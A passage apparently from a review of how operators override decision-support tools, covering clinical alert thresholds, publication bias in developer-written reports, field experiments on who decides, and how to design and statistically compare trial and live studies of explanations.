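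Changing the threshold for an alert can greatly affect the override rate even when operators' judgement stays the same. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. A redesign with stricter criteria cut the number of alerts by 75 percent, and acceptance improved. The source gives no new override rate, but a doctor who accepted only significant alerts would have overridden 92 percent before the redesign. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about 4 of the remaining 12 per admission would be significant, and the same doctor would override about 68 percent.

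A lower override rate is not always an improvement. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found, from a review of medical records, that only 7.3 percent of alerts were clinically appropriate. If physicians had accepted most of the alerts, patients would have been worse off.

Developers often report on their own products. LinkedIn employees wrote both reports on LinkedIn's tools, and the clinical override report's first author works for Zyter|TruCare, a health software company. Their results may still be right, but selective publication is a greater danger than who wrote the reports. If 40 companies tested useless explanations at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one would find a significant gain by chance, and that company would have the most reason to publish.

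Randomised field experiments avoid many of these faults, but they often vary something other than the explanation. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes an experiment at a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice where a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* tested whether a car-parts retailer should let its merchants override a tool. Both experiments examined who should decide rather than what the decision-maker should see.

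### What a usable report would contain

A report from a live tool should include:

- the number of operators, their experience, and how long they had used the tool
- a picture of the screen with and without the explanation, and how often operators opened it
- a randomly chosen group that saw the same recommendations without explanations
- the model version, the cut-offs and the rules for sending cases to operators, with the date of every change
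- correct and wrong overrides, as well as the errors that operators accepted
- handling times, escalations and the time senior reviewers spent
- margins of error that allow for many decisions by the same people
- who built the tool, who analysed the data, and which measures they chose in advance

An organisation that reviews only overridden cases can find out how many overrides were right, but not how many errors operators accepted. To estimate that number, it also needs to check a random sample of accepted recommendations. If it cannot permanently withhold explanations from some operators, it can introduce explanations to teams in a random order and compare teams that have them with teams still waiting.

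For some decisions, an organisation can test overrides directly. In one of their pricing experiments, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden and colleagues blocked some of the price changes that people had proposed and compared the results with those of similar proposals that went ahead. They blocked only proposals that were forecast to do badly, so the result doesn't apply to overrides in general. A company could instead block a small random sample of all overrides, which would be reasonable for shirt prices but not for a doctor's decision to ignore a warning about a dangerous dose.

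### Testing whether trial results carry over

Researchers would need to run a trial and a live experiment in the same organisation to find out whether trials predict what happens in ordinary work. Operators would first decide past cases with and without explanations, as the fraud analysts did. They would then use the same model and display on live cases, with explanations again randomised. If the effects differed, the cause would have to be the conditions of real work, such as time pressure, responsibility for the outcome or growing familiarity with the display. The experiment at the European employment service tested live cases but had no matching trial on past cases.

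The comparison needs a lot of data because both estimates are uncertain. If the two sets of cases are independent, then

margin of error of the difference = √(trial margin² + live margin²)

For example, explanations might lower the share of model errors that operators catch by 10 percentage points in the trial and by 4 points in live use, each with a margin of error of 6 points. The difference would be 6 points with a margin of about 8.5, so the researchers could not tell whether the effect was really smaller in live use. Halving both margins would take roughly four times as many model errors, and most organisations would have to insert some of them deliberately.

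To test whether trials predict live results, researchers would need paired trial and live data from perhaps ten organisations with different tasks, since a trial might predict live results well in fraud review and badly in a hospital. They would have to publish each trial's result before the live data came in. They could then check whether the displays that worked best in trials also worked best in use. It would be just as useful to know whether trials correctly predict the direction of the effect, even if not its size, because an organisation choosing between two displays mainly needs to know which one is better.
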